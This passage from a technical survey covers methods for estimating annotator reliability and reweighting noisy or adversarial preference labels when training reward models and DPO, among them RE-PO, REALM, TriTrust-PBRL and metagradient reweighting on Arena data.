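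All of these ranking methods rely on the same items appearing in many comparisons. In language-model data, most responses appear in only one, so a separate score for each response could be chosen to fit any label. A reward model solves this problem by scoring new responses from their content, so that one annotator's labels affect the scores used to assess another's. Hosseini and colleagues use a neural reward model this way for simulated robots, and their experts can label entirely different sets of pairs.

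### RE-PO: learning reliability during preference training

*RE-PO* applies the same idea to language models. Every annotator starts with a reliability of η = 0.9, and each training batch has three steps. The first computes ρ, the probability that a label is correct given the annotator's reliability and the model's current margin.

Suppose an annotator with η = 0.9 provides a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.2. Then ρ = (0.9 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69, so the label is still probably right because the annotator is so reliable. If the model gives the label a probability of only 0.05, ρ falls to 0.32 and the label is probably wrong.

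The second step trains the language model with the soft-label loss, using ρ as the soft label. The third step updates the annotator's reliability with a running average:

η ← 0.9 η + 0.1 × (average ρ of the annotator's labels in the batch)

A single label with ρ = 0.32 would lower η from 0.90 to 0.84. Because a running average gives older labels less and less weight, the estimate for an annotator who contributes one label per batch is about as precise as a simple average of 19 labels, however many labels the annotator contributes in total.

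The pull on the margin is ρ − σ(m), as under the flip-probability loss, and ρ is always larger than σ(m) when η is above one half. Training therefore does not reverse direction in that case, although *RE-PO* states that it does when ρ is low. In the last example the pull is 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.27 towards the recorded label, compared with 0.95 under plain DPO. *RE-PO*'s contribution is to learn η for each annotator.

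At the start of DPO, every margin is zero, so ρ equals η and the estimated reliabilities do not change. They change only as the margins move away from zero. To test whether they change correctly, the researchers treated GPT-4o's preferences as the truth and randomly flipped some labels from one of two simulated annotators. The estimates stayed close to both annotators' true reliabilities, even as the researchers flipped more labels.

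Some of the labels that RE-PO rates as unlikely to be correct in real data are plainly wrong. In one example, the prompt calls for the topic of a text as a single number. Both responses begin with the right number, but the one labelled preferred continues with a long series of invented problems and answers, some of them wrong. RE-PO gives this label a 0.037 probability of being correct.

The main experiments measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

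| Training data | Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 227 annotators | Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| MultiPref, 227 annotators | Mistral-7B | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, one virtual annotator | Llama-3-8B | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, one virtual annotator | Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 35.5 |

A second AI judge gave similar results on MultiPref (36.3% to 40.4% for Llama-3-8B), so the gains there do not depend on one judge. The UltraFeedback data contain no annotator identities, so *RE-PO* treats all the labels as the work of one virtual annotator and in effect learns a single noise rate for the whole dataset. Yet the average gain was larger on UltraFeedback than on MultiPref. The experiments therefore support the loss, but they do not show that the gains come from knowing which annotator gave each label. Training on MultiPref with one shared η, or with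 the annotator identities shuffled, would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of knowing the annotators.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Mistral-7B's 35.5% win rate depends on starting at η = 0.9 and giving each new batch a weight of 0.1. With starting values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the win rate was about 31%, and with other batch weights it ranged from 30.1% to 33.4%. All of these beat DPO's 28.5%, but the main experiments use the settings that scored best on this same test, which probably overstates the gain.

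RE-PO also works with losses other than DPO. It turns a loss into a probability by comparing the loss on a label with the loss on its reverse:

P(label) = σ(loss on the reversed label − loss on the label)

For DPO, this reduces to σ(m). RE-PO improved on the standard loss for both models with DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO. Ordinary label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of loss and model.

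### How to read the estimated reliabilities

RGPO and RE-PO rate the same 227 people very differently. RGPO's scores average 0.646, while RE-PO puts most annotators close to 1 and a smaller group well below. The gap comes partly from how RGPO's score treats ties and partly from how RE-PO handles split votes. If three people choose A and one chooses B, the model can settle on a probability of 75% for A. With η = 0.95, the outvoted label still has ρ = 0.86. RE-PO treats the split as evidence that the responses are close, so the dissenter's estimated reliability barely falls. Raising the starting value of RE-PO's reliability estimates from 0.80 to 0.99 also moved the main group closer to 1, although the low group remained.

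Estimates of annotator reliability rank annotators more dependably than they measure how reliable each one is. *REALM* (2026) learns one number per annotator while fine-tuning a language model on answers from unreliable people, without any known correct answers. In tests on five datasets, each with three groups of simulated annotators, it ranked the annotators correctly in all 15 cases. On the four datasets with more than two possible answers, annotators with a true expertise of 0.9 received estimates between 0.81 and 0.99, and those with 0.1 received estimates between 0.00 and 0.26. But on the one dataset with two possible answers, even the reliable annotator's estimate fell to 0.28. Preference labels also have two possible values, so annotator reliability may be similarly hard to estimate from them, although REALM's model differs from the flip model that RE-PO uses. The next section covers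 whether such data can determine annotator reliability at all.

### Labelling costs and annotators with few labels

Collecting several labels per pair reduces the number of pairs that a fixed number of labels can cover. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule, MultiPref's 41,844 labels would be equivalent to about 15,000 clean ones if each covered a different pair and 80% were correct. MultiPref instead collected four labels per pair, which can yield at most 10,461 correct preferences. If new pairs are easy to generate, a model learns more when each label goes to a different pair.

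When several people label the same pairs, a developer can estimate each annotator's reliability without the model, so the model's biases cannot affect the estimates. Those biases can affect RE-PO's estimates, and its proof that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities assumes that the model's probabilities are already correct. As a compromise, a developer could have several people label a small share of the pairs and use those pairs to check the estimates from the rest.

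The methods also make opposite assumptions about newcomers. RGPO gives a score of exactly one third to any annotator who has used only one of the three options, which includes everyone with a single label. The corresponding confusion matrix treats that label as equally likely whatever the true answer is, so the vote doesn't affect the inferred answer. Huang and colleagues confirm that most annotators with scores below 0.4 had very few labels. BoRaEM's prior likewise keeps trust in newcomers near zero. RE-PO instead gives newcomers high trust, starting them at 0.9. After five labels in separate batches, that starting value still carries 59% of the weight in an annotator's estimate.

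Trusting new annotators makes sense if they are vetted specialists, but it is dangerous on an open website, where an attacker can keep creating new accounts. The starting level of trust should therefore depend on what the developer knows about where the labels came from. With many labels, a different error is possible. All these methods measure agreement with other annotators or with the model, so a careful person who consistently wants something different can look unreliable.

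### Reliability that varies by topic

Giving each annotator a single reliability causes the same problem as using one noise rate for two sources, because a person can be more accurate on some topics than on others. Suppose an annotator is right 95% of the time on programming and 65% of the time on medicine, and labels equally many pairs of each, so that their overall reliability is 80%. If the model gives one of their labels a probability of 0.2, RE-PO's formula with η = 0.8 puts the chance that the label is correct at 50%. With the right reliability for each topic, the chance would be 83% for a programming label and 32% for a medical one.

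Agreement between annotators varies by topic. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. These figures describe the group, so they do not show that particular experts were better at particular topics. The low agreement on the arts may also reflect differences in taste, in which case it would be a mistake to lower everyone's estimated reliability there.

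*The Expertise Problem* (2022) replaces a constant level of trust in each annotator with a function of the pair being compared, and uses that function to choose which annotator to ask. Hosseini and colleagues point out that its experiments specify the function in advance and leave estimating it as a separate problem. They also describe a method by Czempin and colleagues that learns context-dependent expertise together with the reward, but needs a trusted set to decide which version of the model to keep. In a variant by Gupta and Narayanan, an annotator's flip probability depends on the pair. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) covers methods for choosing what to label next, including one that estimates expertise for each combination of annotator and topic, and another that lets expertise change as annotators learn.

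The average MultiPref annotator gave 184 labels, which is too few to estimate their reliability precisely on each topic. If those labels covered 20 topics evenly, there would be about nine for each. Even if a developer knew the correct answers, an estimate from nine labels would have a standard error of 13 percentage points, compared with 3 for an estimate of overall reliability from all 184.

A sensible compromise is to start each topic's estimate at the annotator's overall reliability and adjust it using their accuracy on that topic. For example, a developer could count an overall reliability of 80% as 20 extra labels, 16 of them correct. If the annotator is then right on 5 of 9 medical pairs, the estimate for medicine falls only to 21/29, or 72%, but if they are right on 50 of 90, it falls to 60%.

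## What can be estimated without ground truth

The methods described so far assess labels and annotators without known correct answers. Each depends instead on an assumption, for example that reliable annotators outnumber hostile ones, and its estimates are only as accurate as that assumption.

### One label per pair

The first assumption is that the model's scores are right. In the most favourable case, a developer knows the true difference in score d between two responses and only has to decide whether someone reversed the label. Even then, a surprising label has two explanations, because under the Bradley–Terry model an honest annotator sometimes picks the lower-scored response. Luo and colleagues show that, if reversed and honest labels are equally common, the best possible rule makes the wrong decision with probability

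1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The rule is to flag every label that contradicts the scores. Reversed labels are usually in the minority, so many of the flagged labels are honest. The last column assumes that 20% of the labels are reversed:

| True difference d | Best possible error | Share of flagged labels that are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 60% |
| 2 | 12% | 35% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 7% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1% |

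At a difference of 1, a developer would make fewer mistakes by flagging nothing.

Finding every reversed label in a large dataset is harder still, because small error rates add up. With n pairs that all have a difference of d, the expected number of wrong decisions is about n · e^(−|d|), which drops below one only when |d| exceeds log n. Luo and colleagues prove that if every difference exceeds log n by some fixed percentage, the best rule's probability of finding all the reversed labels approaches 1 as n grows. If a fixed share of the pairs have differences below some constant, that probability approaches zero for any method. For the 19,852 pairs in their language-model test, log n is 9.9. At that difference, an honest annotator would pick the lower-scored response about once in 20,000 comparisons, and few real comparisons are that one-sided.

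A developer also cannot estimate a degree of reliability from one label. An annotator with an 80% chance of reporting the true preference and one with a 60% chance can both produce the same label. Luo and colleagues therefore assume in their proofs that each label is either fully reliable or fully reversed. To estimate anything in between, a developer has to pool labels, either several on one pair or many from one annotator.

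### Unreliable annotators or close calls

Pooled labels on a single pair cannot separate the annotators' reliability from the true difference between the responses, however many labels there are. Suppose 80% of a very large number of labels favour response A. Perfectly reliable annotators (η = 1) would produce this split if the true difference were 1.39, annotators with η = 0.9 if it were 1.95, and annotators with η = 0.8 if A were infinitely better.

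Comparing annotators helps only in part. The flip-probability formula can be written as

P(label favours A) = ½ + (η − ½) t, with t = 2σ(d) − 1

so the labels reveal only the product of η − ½ and t. If one annotator chooses A 80% of the time and another 65%, the first has twice the second's excess over one half. Reliabilities of 1 and 0.75 fit these figures, and so do 0.9 and 0.7 with a larger difference between the responses. The labels therefore show which annotator is better, but not how good either of them is. A flexible model that can choose a separate margin for every pair has the same freedom across the whole dataset.

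Further assumptions can remove this freedom. Under the Bradley–Terry model, score differences add up, so if 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the model predicts that 94% prefer A to C when η = 1 and 88% when η = 0.9. Testing these predictions requires responses that appear in several comparisons, which are rare in language-model data, and relies on the Bradley–Terry formula being exactly right. Very easy pairs also constrain η. If annotators pick the same response 97% of the time on some pair, η must be at least 0.97. A developer who assumes that every attentive person would agree on certain pairs can estimate η directly from the agreement rate on those pairs.

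Luo and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of direction (which features people prefer) and scale (how strongly they prefer them). Clear-cut pairs show the direction, but only close calls show the scale. A reversed label on a close call looks like ordinary disagreement, so it biases any estimate of the scale. If flips are random and the features are distributed symmetrically, plain DPO should still learn the right direction, but with too small a scale. The error in scale is harmless when a developer only needs to rank responses, but it matters in RLHF, where training balances the reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

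### Reliable or reversed

Labels alone are also not enough to tell which annotators tend to favor the better response and which tend to favor the worse one. If trust α can be negative, flipping the sign of every α and every reward fits the data exactly as well.

Hosseini and colleagues designed TriTrust-PBRL (preference-based reinforcement learning) around this problem. One neural network supplies the rewards for all experts, and each expert k has a trust α_k. With the rewards held fixed, training raises an expert's trust if that expert's labels agree with the rewards and lowers it, eventually below zero, if they disagree. Random labels push the trust back towards zero on average.

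Every trust starts at 0.01, which would leave the reward network with almost no gradient. The method therefore compresses each trust and divides it by the largest:

a_k = tanh(α_k)
ā_k = a_k / (largest |a| among the experts)

All experts start with ā = 1, so the first update is ordinary Bradley–Terry training. From then on, training follows two paths. Writing m for the reward of the chosen movement minus that of the rejected one, K for the number of experts and L(m) for −log σ(m), the two losses are

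reward loss = average of w_k L(ā_k m), with the trusts held fixed
trust loss = average of L(ā_k m), with the rewards held fixed
w_k = K |a_k| / (sum of |a| over the experts)

The extra weight w_k further reduces the influence of random experts. An expert with a tenth of the highest trust has about a hundredth of the most trusted expert's influence on the reward, because w_k and ā_k are both smaller. Adversarial experts keep their influence because w_k doesn't depend on the sign of the trust. The losses are separate because w_k depends on the trusts, and training could otherwise lower the reward loss by changing the weights instead of the rewards.

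Hosseini and colleagues also prove what this kind of data can determine, given the exact probability of every choice by every expert. The theorem has two conditions, both concerning overlap:

- Comparisons must link all the movements, directly or through a chain, and the experts who made them must have nonzero trust.
- Shared pairs must link those experts. Two experts are linked if they labelled the same pair and its two movements have different rewards, and a chain of such links must connect everyone.

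In the proof, each probability determines an expert's trust times a reward difference. When two experts have labelled the same pair, dividing one product by the other gives the ratio of their trusts, and the chains extend this to all the experts. The only change that leaves the probabilities the same is replacing R with aR + b and every α with α/a, for some nonzero a. Scaling the trusts so that the largest has size 1 fixes the size of a at 1, but not its sign. This scaling is a convention, so the most trusted expert gets a trust of 1 or −1 even if their labels are quite noisy.

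Language-model data can easily violate the second condition. If one vendor labels only programming pairs and another only conversation, a sufficiently flexible model could reverse all the rewards for conversation, along with the estimated trust in that vendor, and fit the data equally well. The theorem doesn't cover Hosseini and colleagues' own experiments either, since each expert labelled separate pairs and only the shared reward network connected the experts.

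An experiment tested which sign training selects, using 500 artificial movements with known rewards and four simulated experts who labelled 256 pairs each. Training ran with 200 random seeds, and a run counted as correct if the learned rewards had a correlation above 0.5 with the true ones.

| Experts | Correct, rewards start at zero | Correct, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
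| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

When all rewards start at zero, the first update counts every expert equally, so the majority determines its direction. The trust estimates then reinforce that direction. With three reliable experts and one adversary, average trust was 0.84 for the reliable experts and −0.84 for the adversary. With three adversaries and one reliable expert, the method learned to trust the adversaries and reverse the reliable expert's preferences.

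A large random start gives the rewards a direction before any label affects them. Hosseini and colleagues argue that training then keeps whichever direction it started with. That alone would make about half the runs correct by chance, so the 18% and 36% suggest that a large start also biases training against the majority. Moderate random starts, close to a network's usual initial values, were correct in at least 92% of runs whenever reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones.

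In place of ground truth, the method assumes that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. Reliable experts don't have to be a majority of all experts, because random ones contribute almost nothing to the direction. In a test of all 66 mixtures of ten experts, training found the correct sign about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal.

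DPO meets the starting condition because every margin is zero at first. A reward model with a randomly initialised output layer does not, but the developer can set that layer to zero instead, as Hosseini and colleagues did. RW-DPO also depends on a majority, but of labels rather than people. Its penalty increases with each reversed label, which favours the solution that reverses fewer.

Signed trust can be very effective when more of the experts are reliable. With one adversary among four simulated experts, a robot arm trained with TriTrust-PBRL pushed an object into a hole in about 85% of attempts, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. RIME reached roughly half the success rate of TriTrust-PBRL, and training without trust weights stayed near zero. An adversary can also be more useful than a random expert. With 500 labels from two reliable and three random experts, a walking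 robot earned a return of 263. Replacing one of the random experts with an adversary raised the return to 533. In another test, with two reliable experts, two random ones and an adversary, the return under signed trust held steady at about 950. Giving each expert a flip probability instead led to slower learning, and the return levelled off at about 850 before dropping to roughly 700 near the end.

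### A model with the right confidence

*RE-PO* proves that its estimates converge to each annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated, so its probabilities equal the true preference probabilities, and that these differ from one half on at least some pairs. Under these assumptions, the likelihood of an annotator's labels, as a function of the reliability η, has a single peak at the true value.

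Calibration fills the gap left by the noise–closeness problem. A model that knows how close each pair is can attribute the remaining disagreement to the annotator. If its confidence is wrong, so is the estimate. Suppose the better response has a true probability of 90% on every pair and an annotator has η = 0.85. The annotator then picks the better response 78% of the time. If the model ranks the pairs correctly, its confidence determines the estimate:

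| Model's probability for the better response | Estimated η |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.85 |
| 98% | 0.79 |

Estimates of annotator reliability are too high if the model is underconfident and too low if it is overconfident. If all annotators label similar pairs, this error multiplies every value of η − ½ by the same factor, so the ranking of annotators doesn't change.

On MultiPref, contrary to the theorem, the starting value influenced the final estimates, so they partly reflect the developer's initial assumption. The researchers also acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. They did not see this in their own tests, which began with instruction-tuned models that already had reasonable preferences.

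### More than two possible answers

Reliability is easier to estimate when a question has more than two answers. *REALM* assumes that an annotator follows the model's prediction with probability β and otherwise guesses evenly among K options:

P(label) = β · P_model(label) + (1 − β)/K

With many options, the pattern of wrong answers helps distinguish guessing from difficulty. Guesses spread evenly over the wrong answers, while a hard question tends to lead people to the same tempting one. With two options there is only one wrong answer, so this pattern can't separate the two. The formula then becomes the flip-probability formula with η = (1 + β)/2, except that η cannot fall below one half.

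The researchers simulated three annotators who were right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time and chose a wrong option at random otherwise. They compared the learned β with these accuracies, but the two are different quantities because guesses are sometimes right. An annotator with accuracy p should have β = (Kp − 1)/(K − 1), or zero if that is negative. Each cell in the table gives this expected value first and the learned value second:

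| Dataset | Options | Right 90% of the time | Right 50% | Right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.02 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0 / 0.02 |
| ARC | 4 | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.71 | 0 / 0.21 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.85 / 0.99 | 0.25 / 0.82 | 0 / 0.00 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.80 / 0.30 | 0 / 0.01 | 0 / 0.00 |

After this conversion, the estimates on RiddleSense and OpenBookQA were very accurate. On ARC and PubMedQA, the method overrated the annotator who was right half the time. On PIQA, where each question has two options, it put the best annotator at 0.30, which is equivalent to η = 0.65, when the correct value was 0.9. PIQA is the only two-option dataset in this test, so the error may be partly due to something else about it.

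A good ranking can be enough to train a better model. REALM reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, on Wikipedia comments that real crowd workers had labelled as personal attacks or not, with one label per comment. The annotators differed more than they would in a typical dataset, because the researchers had selected the 150 workers who agreed most with reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. On a dataset of emotions labelled by trained raters of similar quality, the method made almost no difference.

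PIQA also provides an exception to the majority rule. With two options, guessing is right half the time, so an annotator who is right only 10% of the time is an adversary. In a pool with one reliable annotator and two such adversaries, 63% of the labels were wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning of the largest model, with 780 million parameters, gave 26% accuracy, well below chance. REALM reached 76%, close to the 78% from training on correct labels, presumably because the model's existing knowledge of the subject was enough to favor the reliable annotator. The smallest model, which scored only 53% even when trained on correct labels, showed almost no benefit. A pretrained model's knowledge can therefore replace a reliable majority if that knowledge is sound on the questions at issue.

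### Errors that annotators share

Most of these methods also assume that annotators' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, so they can overestimate the accuracy of annotators who share a bias.

Suppose three AI judges always choose the longer response, which is the better one on 70% of the pairs. Two people label the same pairs, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of length and of each other. The judges always agree, so they win every vote. Expectation-maximization that starts from the majority vote takes "longer" as the correct answer and never leaves that solution. The judges get an estimated accuracy of 100%. The people chose the longer response in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of cases, so that becomes their estimate:

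| Source | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI judge | 70% | 100% |
| Each person | 90% | 66% |

More pairs would only make the wrong estimates more precise. Collecting one label per pair in the same proportions would not help either. On pairs where the longer response is worse, 64% of the labels would still favour it (all those from the judges and a tenth of those from the people), so a reward model that can detect length would learn to prefer the longer response. Hosseini and colleagues' test with three adversarial experts shows the same problem in an extreme form. The three labelled separate pairs, but their shared tendency still made them look reliable.

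A developer can reduce the risk by counting closely related sources as one. In this example, treating the three judges as a single source would leave the two people in the majority. But the developer would need to know which sources make the same mistakes, and cannot tell from the labels whether two annotators agree because both are right or because both are biased.

### Checking effort instead of truth

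Employers can also measure how carefully annotators work. Liu and colleagues compare two ways of estimating c, the share of pairs that an annotator judges carefully instead of guessing.

The usual way is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. The annotator and the expert agree with probability

½ + ½ s c

where s measures how clear the pairs are. If careful annotators choose response A with probability p and experts with probability q, s is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½). When most pairs are close calls, s is small and even a careful annotator often disagrees with the expert. Liu and colleagues calculate that, for three of four preference datasets, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 pairs per annotator, even with a test that used the true preference probabilities. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, the experts might as well do much of the labelling themselves.

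Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice and count how often they give the same answer. If a careful annotator still changes a share δ/2 of the answers, the two labels match with probability

½ + ½ (1 − δ) c

Repeated questions are therefore more informative than expert checks whenever 1 − δ is larger than s, by an amount that depends on δ. Liu and colleagues set δ to 0.02 in their payment calculations, which means a careful person changes 1% of their answers. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people gave the same answer after three days 68% of the time. If all of them were careful, δ would be 0.64.

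The next table compares these cases for a developer who wants to distinguish an always careful annotator from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. The first row assumes that annotators and experts each favour the same response with 75% probability, which gives s = 0.25. The last column gives rough estimates from the formulas above.

| Check | Agreement, always careful | Agreement, careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
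|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, s = 0.25 | 62.5% | 60.0% | 4,100 |
| Repeated question, δ = 0.02 | 99.0% | 89.2% | 50 |
| Repeated question, δ = 0.64 | 68.0% | 64.4% | 1,900 |

When annotators answer very consistently, repeated questions are a sensitive test, and few are needed. At the consistency observed in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they still work better than expert checks on unclear pairs, but the number needed is impractical. Repeating a question soon after it first appears would raise agreement, though partly because people would remember their answers.

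A company can also base pay on these checks. Liu and colleagues compare two simple contracts with the ideal case, where the company can observe the annotator's effort directly. The first pays a fixed bonus if the annotator passes a threshold, such as 45 matching answers out of 50. The second pays in proportion to the share of matching answers. With n checks, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks as 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and as 1/n under proportional pay. No contract can improve on the 1/n rate. To halve the loss, a company needs twice as many checks under proportional pay but nearly four times as many under the bonus.

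The loss arises because even a careful annotator can miss a threshold through bad luck, and someone who dislikes uncertain income will want higher pay to accept that risk. If annotators cared only about their average pay, proportional pay would reach the ideal with any number of checks. The comparison between the contracts also assumes that effort is continuous. When annotators can choose only among a few fixed levels, bonuses come closest to the ideal.

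Both the checks and the payments reward consistency, which is not the same as accuracy. An annotator who always picks the longer response will answer a repeated question the same way and collect full pay for very little work. Swapping the order of the responses in the repeated question would catch people who always click the left one, but a company needs at least a few pairs with known answers to catch annotators who follow a rule based on the text.

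## Learning weights from a small trusted set

Developers can use pairs with known answers to weight a whole dataset, as well as to identify unreliable annotators. The developer collects a trusted set, usually a few hundred to a few thousand pairs, and searches for the weights on the large, doubtful dataset that make a model trained on it do best on the trusted pairs. This method doesn't require a reliable majority of annotators or a record of who supplied each label, but the result depends heavily on the trusted set.

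### Weighting as an optimization problem

Let J be the average loss on the trusted set and θ(w) the model that results from training with weights w. The problem has two levels:

choose weights w ≥ 0 to minimise J(θ(w)),
where θ(w) minimises the sum of wᵢ L(mᵢ) over the training pairs

Nobody can train a model for every possible set of weights, so the methods use the derivative of J with respect to each weight. The simplest version looks only one training step ahead. For a step of size s,

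∂J/∂wᵢ = −s σ(−mᵢ) × average over trusted pairs j of [σ(−mⱼ) ∇mᵢ · ∇mⱼ]

where ∇m is the direction in which the model's parameters must move to raise a pair's margin. A training pair gains weight if raising its margin also raises the margins of trusted pairs, especially those the model still gets wrong. Reversing a label reverses ∇mᵢ, so a flipped label on a subject that the trusted set covers tends to lose weight. For a correct label on an unrelated subject, the product may be close to zero or even negative. The weights therefore reflect relevance as well as reliability.

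Mengye Ren and colleagues introduced this one-step reweighting in 2018, and a year later Meta-Weight-Net learned a function that turns an example's loss into its weight. Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, instead ask how the finished model would change if one example counted slightly more:

∂J/∂wᵢ = −∇J · H⁻¹ ∇L(mᵢ)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used such scores to decide which labels a person should check first. They flipped 10% of the training labels and simulated the checking. Checking the most influential examples first repaired the data with fewer checks than checking the highest-loss examples first. They had no trusted set in that test, so they measured each example's influence on its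 own loss.

In the ideal case, two-level weights remove the effect of noise completely. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A, but 20% of the labels are flipped, so only 74% of the recorded labels favour A. Unweighted training settles at a margin of log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 instead of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Giving the labels for A 3.16 times the weight of the labels for B restores the margin of 2.20. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, prove that the best weights always have the ratio that restores the clean margin. Their proof assumes that each label on each pair can have its own weight and that every pair in the training data could also have entered the trusted set. A trusted set made up only of programming questions does not meet the second condition if the training data includes poetry.

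Qu and colleagues then propose a method that needs no trusted set. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back, and looks for weights under which the trained model's preference between the two responses stays the same. But the responses do not change, so a model that always prefers the longer one would pass this test.

### Metagradients over training segments

A single step is a poor guide to a whole training run, because its immediate effect can differ from its effect many steps later. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, differentiate through long stretches of training instead. The resulting derivative, called a metagradient, covers every update in the stretch, including the optimizer's own calculations. Their procedure has four steps:

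1. Give every pair a weight of 1 and divide the training run into segments, typically 10 or 20.
2. Train through one segment with the current weights.
3. Compute how each weight affected the trusted-set loss at the end of the segment, and adjust the weights to lower that loss, without letting any fall below zero.
4. Continue with the next segment. After a full run, restart the model from its original parameters but keep the weights.

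With 30,000 pairs, a run takes 234 steps. Updating the weights after every step would amount to the one-step method, and Driss and colleagues found that segments this short made the results much worse. They suggest this may explain some earlier failures of reweighting.

Metagradients do not require training to have converged, so the weights suit the length of run used to learn them. The reward models here trained for only one pass over the data, stopping well before multipliers lose their effect. The weights also stay moderate. In the comparison with other selection methods, each update moved a weight by 0.1, so ten runs could at most reduce a pair's weight to zero or double it.

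A list of weights is useless for new data, so Driss and colleagues also learn a formula that computes a weight from the text:

w = log(1 + exp(a · φ + b))

A fixed embedding model converts the prompt and the two responses into the vector φ, which holds 4,608 numbers. Only a and b are learned, 4,609 numbers in total. On a pool of about 45,000 pairs, this formula did about as well as learning a separate weight for each pair. Because it adds separate contributions from the prompt and each response, it can give more weight to certain topics or styles, but it cannot measure whether a response fits its prompt.

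Metagradients take a lot of compute, so the researchers learned the weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and reused them to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Training with either kind of weights did better than unweighted training at every size. The formula also worked when they learned it on a pool with 45,000 human-labelled pairs and applied it to one with all 155,577.

### The Arena experiments

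The training data came from Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Three of the paper's seven authors work at Hiddenweights, a company whose name matches the method's purpose, and the other four at Arena, so all of them have an interest in the results. They used three sources of labels:

- 155,577 votes by Arena users, without ties
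- 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or attackers
- labels by Gemini 3 Flash for the same pairs as the human votes, with which it agreed 68% of the time

They also used two trusted sets, Expert and STEM. Expert has 3,000 Arena comparisons on sophisticated, specialised prompts, and another 547 for testing. STEM has 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and programming, and the same number for testing. Its labels come from HelpSteer3's qualified annotators and from checks of mathematical correctness.

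Training on all the human votes without weights gave a test loss of 0.663 on STEM, and learned weights lowered it to 0.557. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little about this domain. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct label rose from 51.5% to 57.3%, which is a clear improvement, but the weighted model still predicts STEM preferences poorly. The loss also depends on the size of the margins, so it doesn't show how many more pairs the model ranked correctly.

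The main alternative is to score each training pair by its estimated effect on the trusted set and keep only the best. Driss and colleagues tested influence functions and two related methods, TracIn and TRAK. On the same data and trusted set, learned weights reached a loss of 0.578 in this comparison, slightly worse than the 0.557 above. The selection methods gave these results:

| Method | Test loss, keeping 90% of pairs | Test loss, keeping 10% | Kept pairs that favour the shorter response, at 10% |
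|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.619 | 1.023 | 45% |
| Influence functions | 0.627 | 1.764 | 57% |
| TracIn | 0.643 | 1.739 | 81% |

In the full pool, 40% of the labels favour the shorter response. Strict selection by TracIn doubled this share, which could teach a model to treat brevity as quality. Repetition may also have contributed to the high losses. The researchers repeated the kept pairs to fill the same number of training steps, so when they kept 10% of the pairs, the model saw each one ten times. Learned weights also had the lowest loss on three other training pools, by 0.025 to 0.033. However, they took more computing time and needed about four full runs to beat the alternatives.

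With Expert as the trusted set, Driss and colleagues added the flagged bot votes to between 10,000 and 100,000 human votes. The bot votes did the most damage when there were few human votes, and the weights compensated for the damage in almost all mixtures. The weights on the bot votes gradually fell during training, although the method had no information about which votes came from bots. However, Arena had already detected these bots, and attackers who evade its detection may also be harder to separate with this method.

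A similar test combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from Gemini. Without weights, the human labels alone gave the best result on Expert, and adding Gemini's labels made that result worse. With weights, the combination did better than the human labels alone. The method learns from the trusted set which AI labels help, whereas the statistical corrections in the next section estimate the AI judge's bias directly.

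The trusted-set loss J can differ from the training loss. The goal of another experiment was to rank language models in the same order as Arena's votes. The reward model scored each language model's answers, and J measured how well the average scores matched that order. Over nine splits, each holding out a different group of language models, the median rank correlation with Arena's ranking was 0.83 without weights, 0.88 with weights learned from the ordinary loss and 0.95 with weights learned from the ranking. In an earlier test, training the reward model directly on the ranking measure gave a correlation of only 0.33, against 0.54 for ordinary training.

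### Training on the trusted pairs instead

A developer with a few thousand trusted pairs should train on most of them and reserve a few hundred for learning the weights. Driss and colleagues compared this split with the alternatives, using about 33,000 human votes and between a quarter and all of the 6,796 STEM pairs. They used the STEM pairs only for training, only for learning the weights, or for both, with 250 for the weights and the rest for training. The split gave the lowest test loss for every number of STEM pairs they tested.

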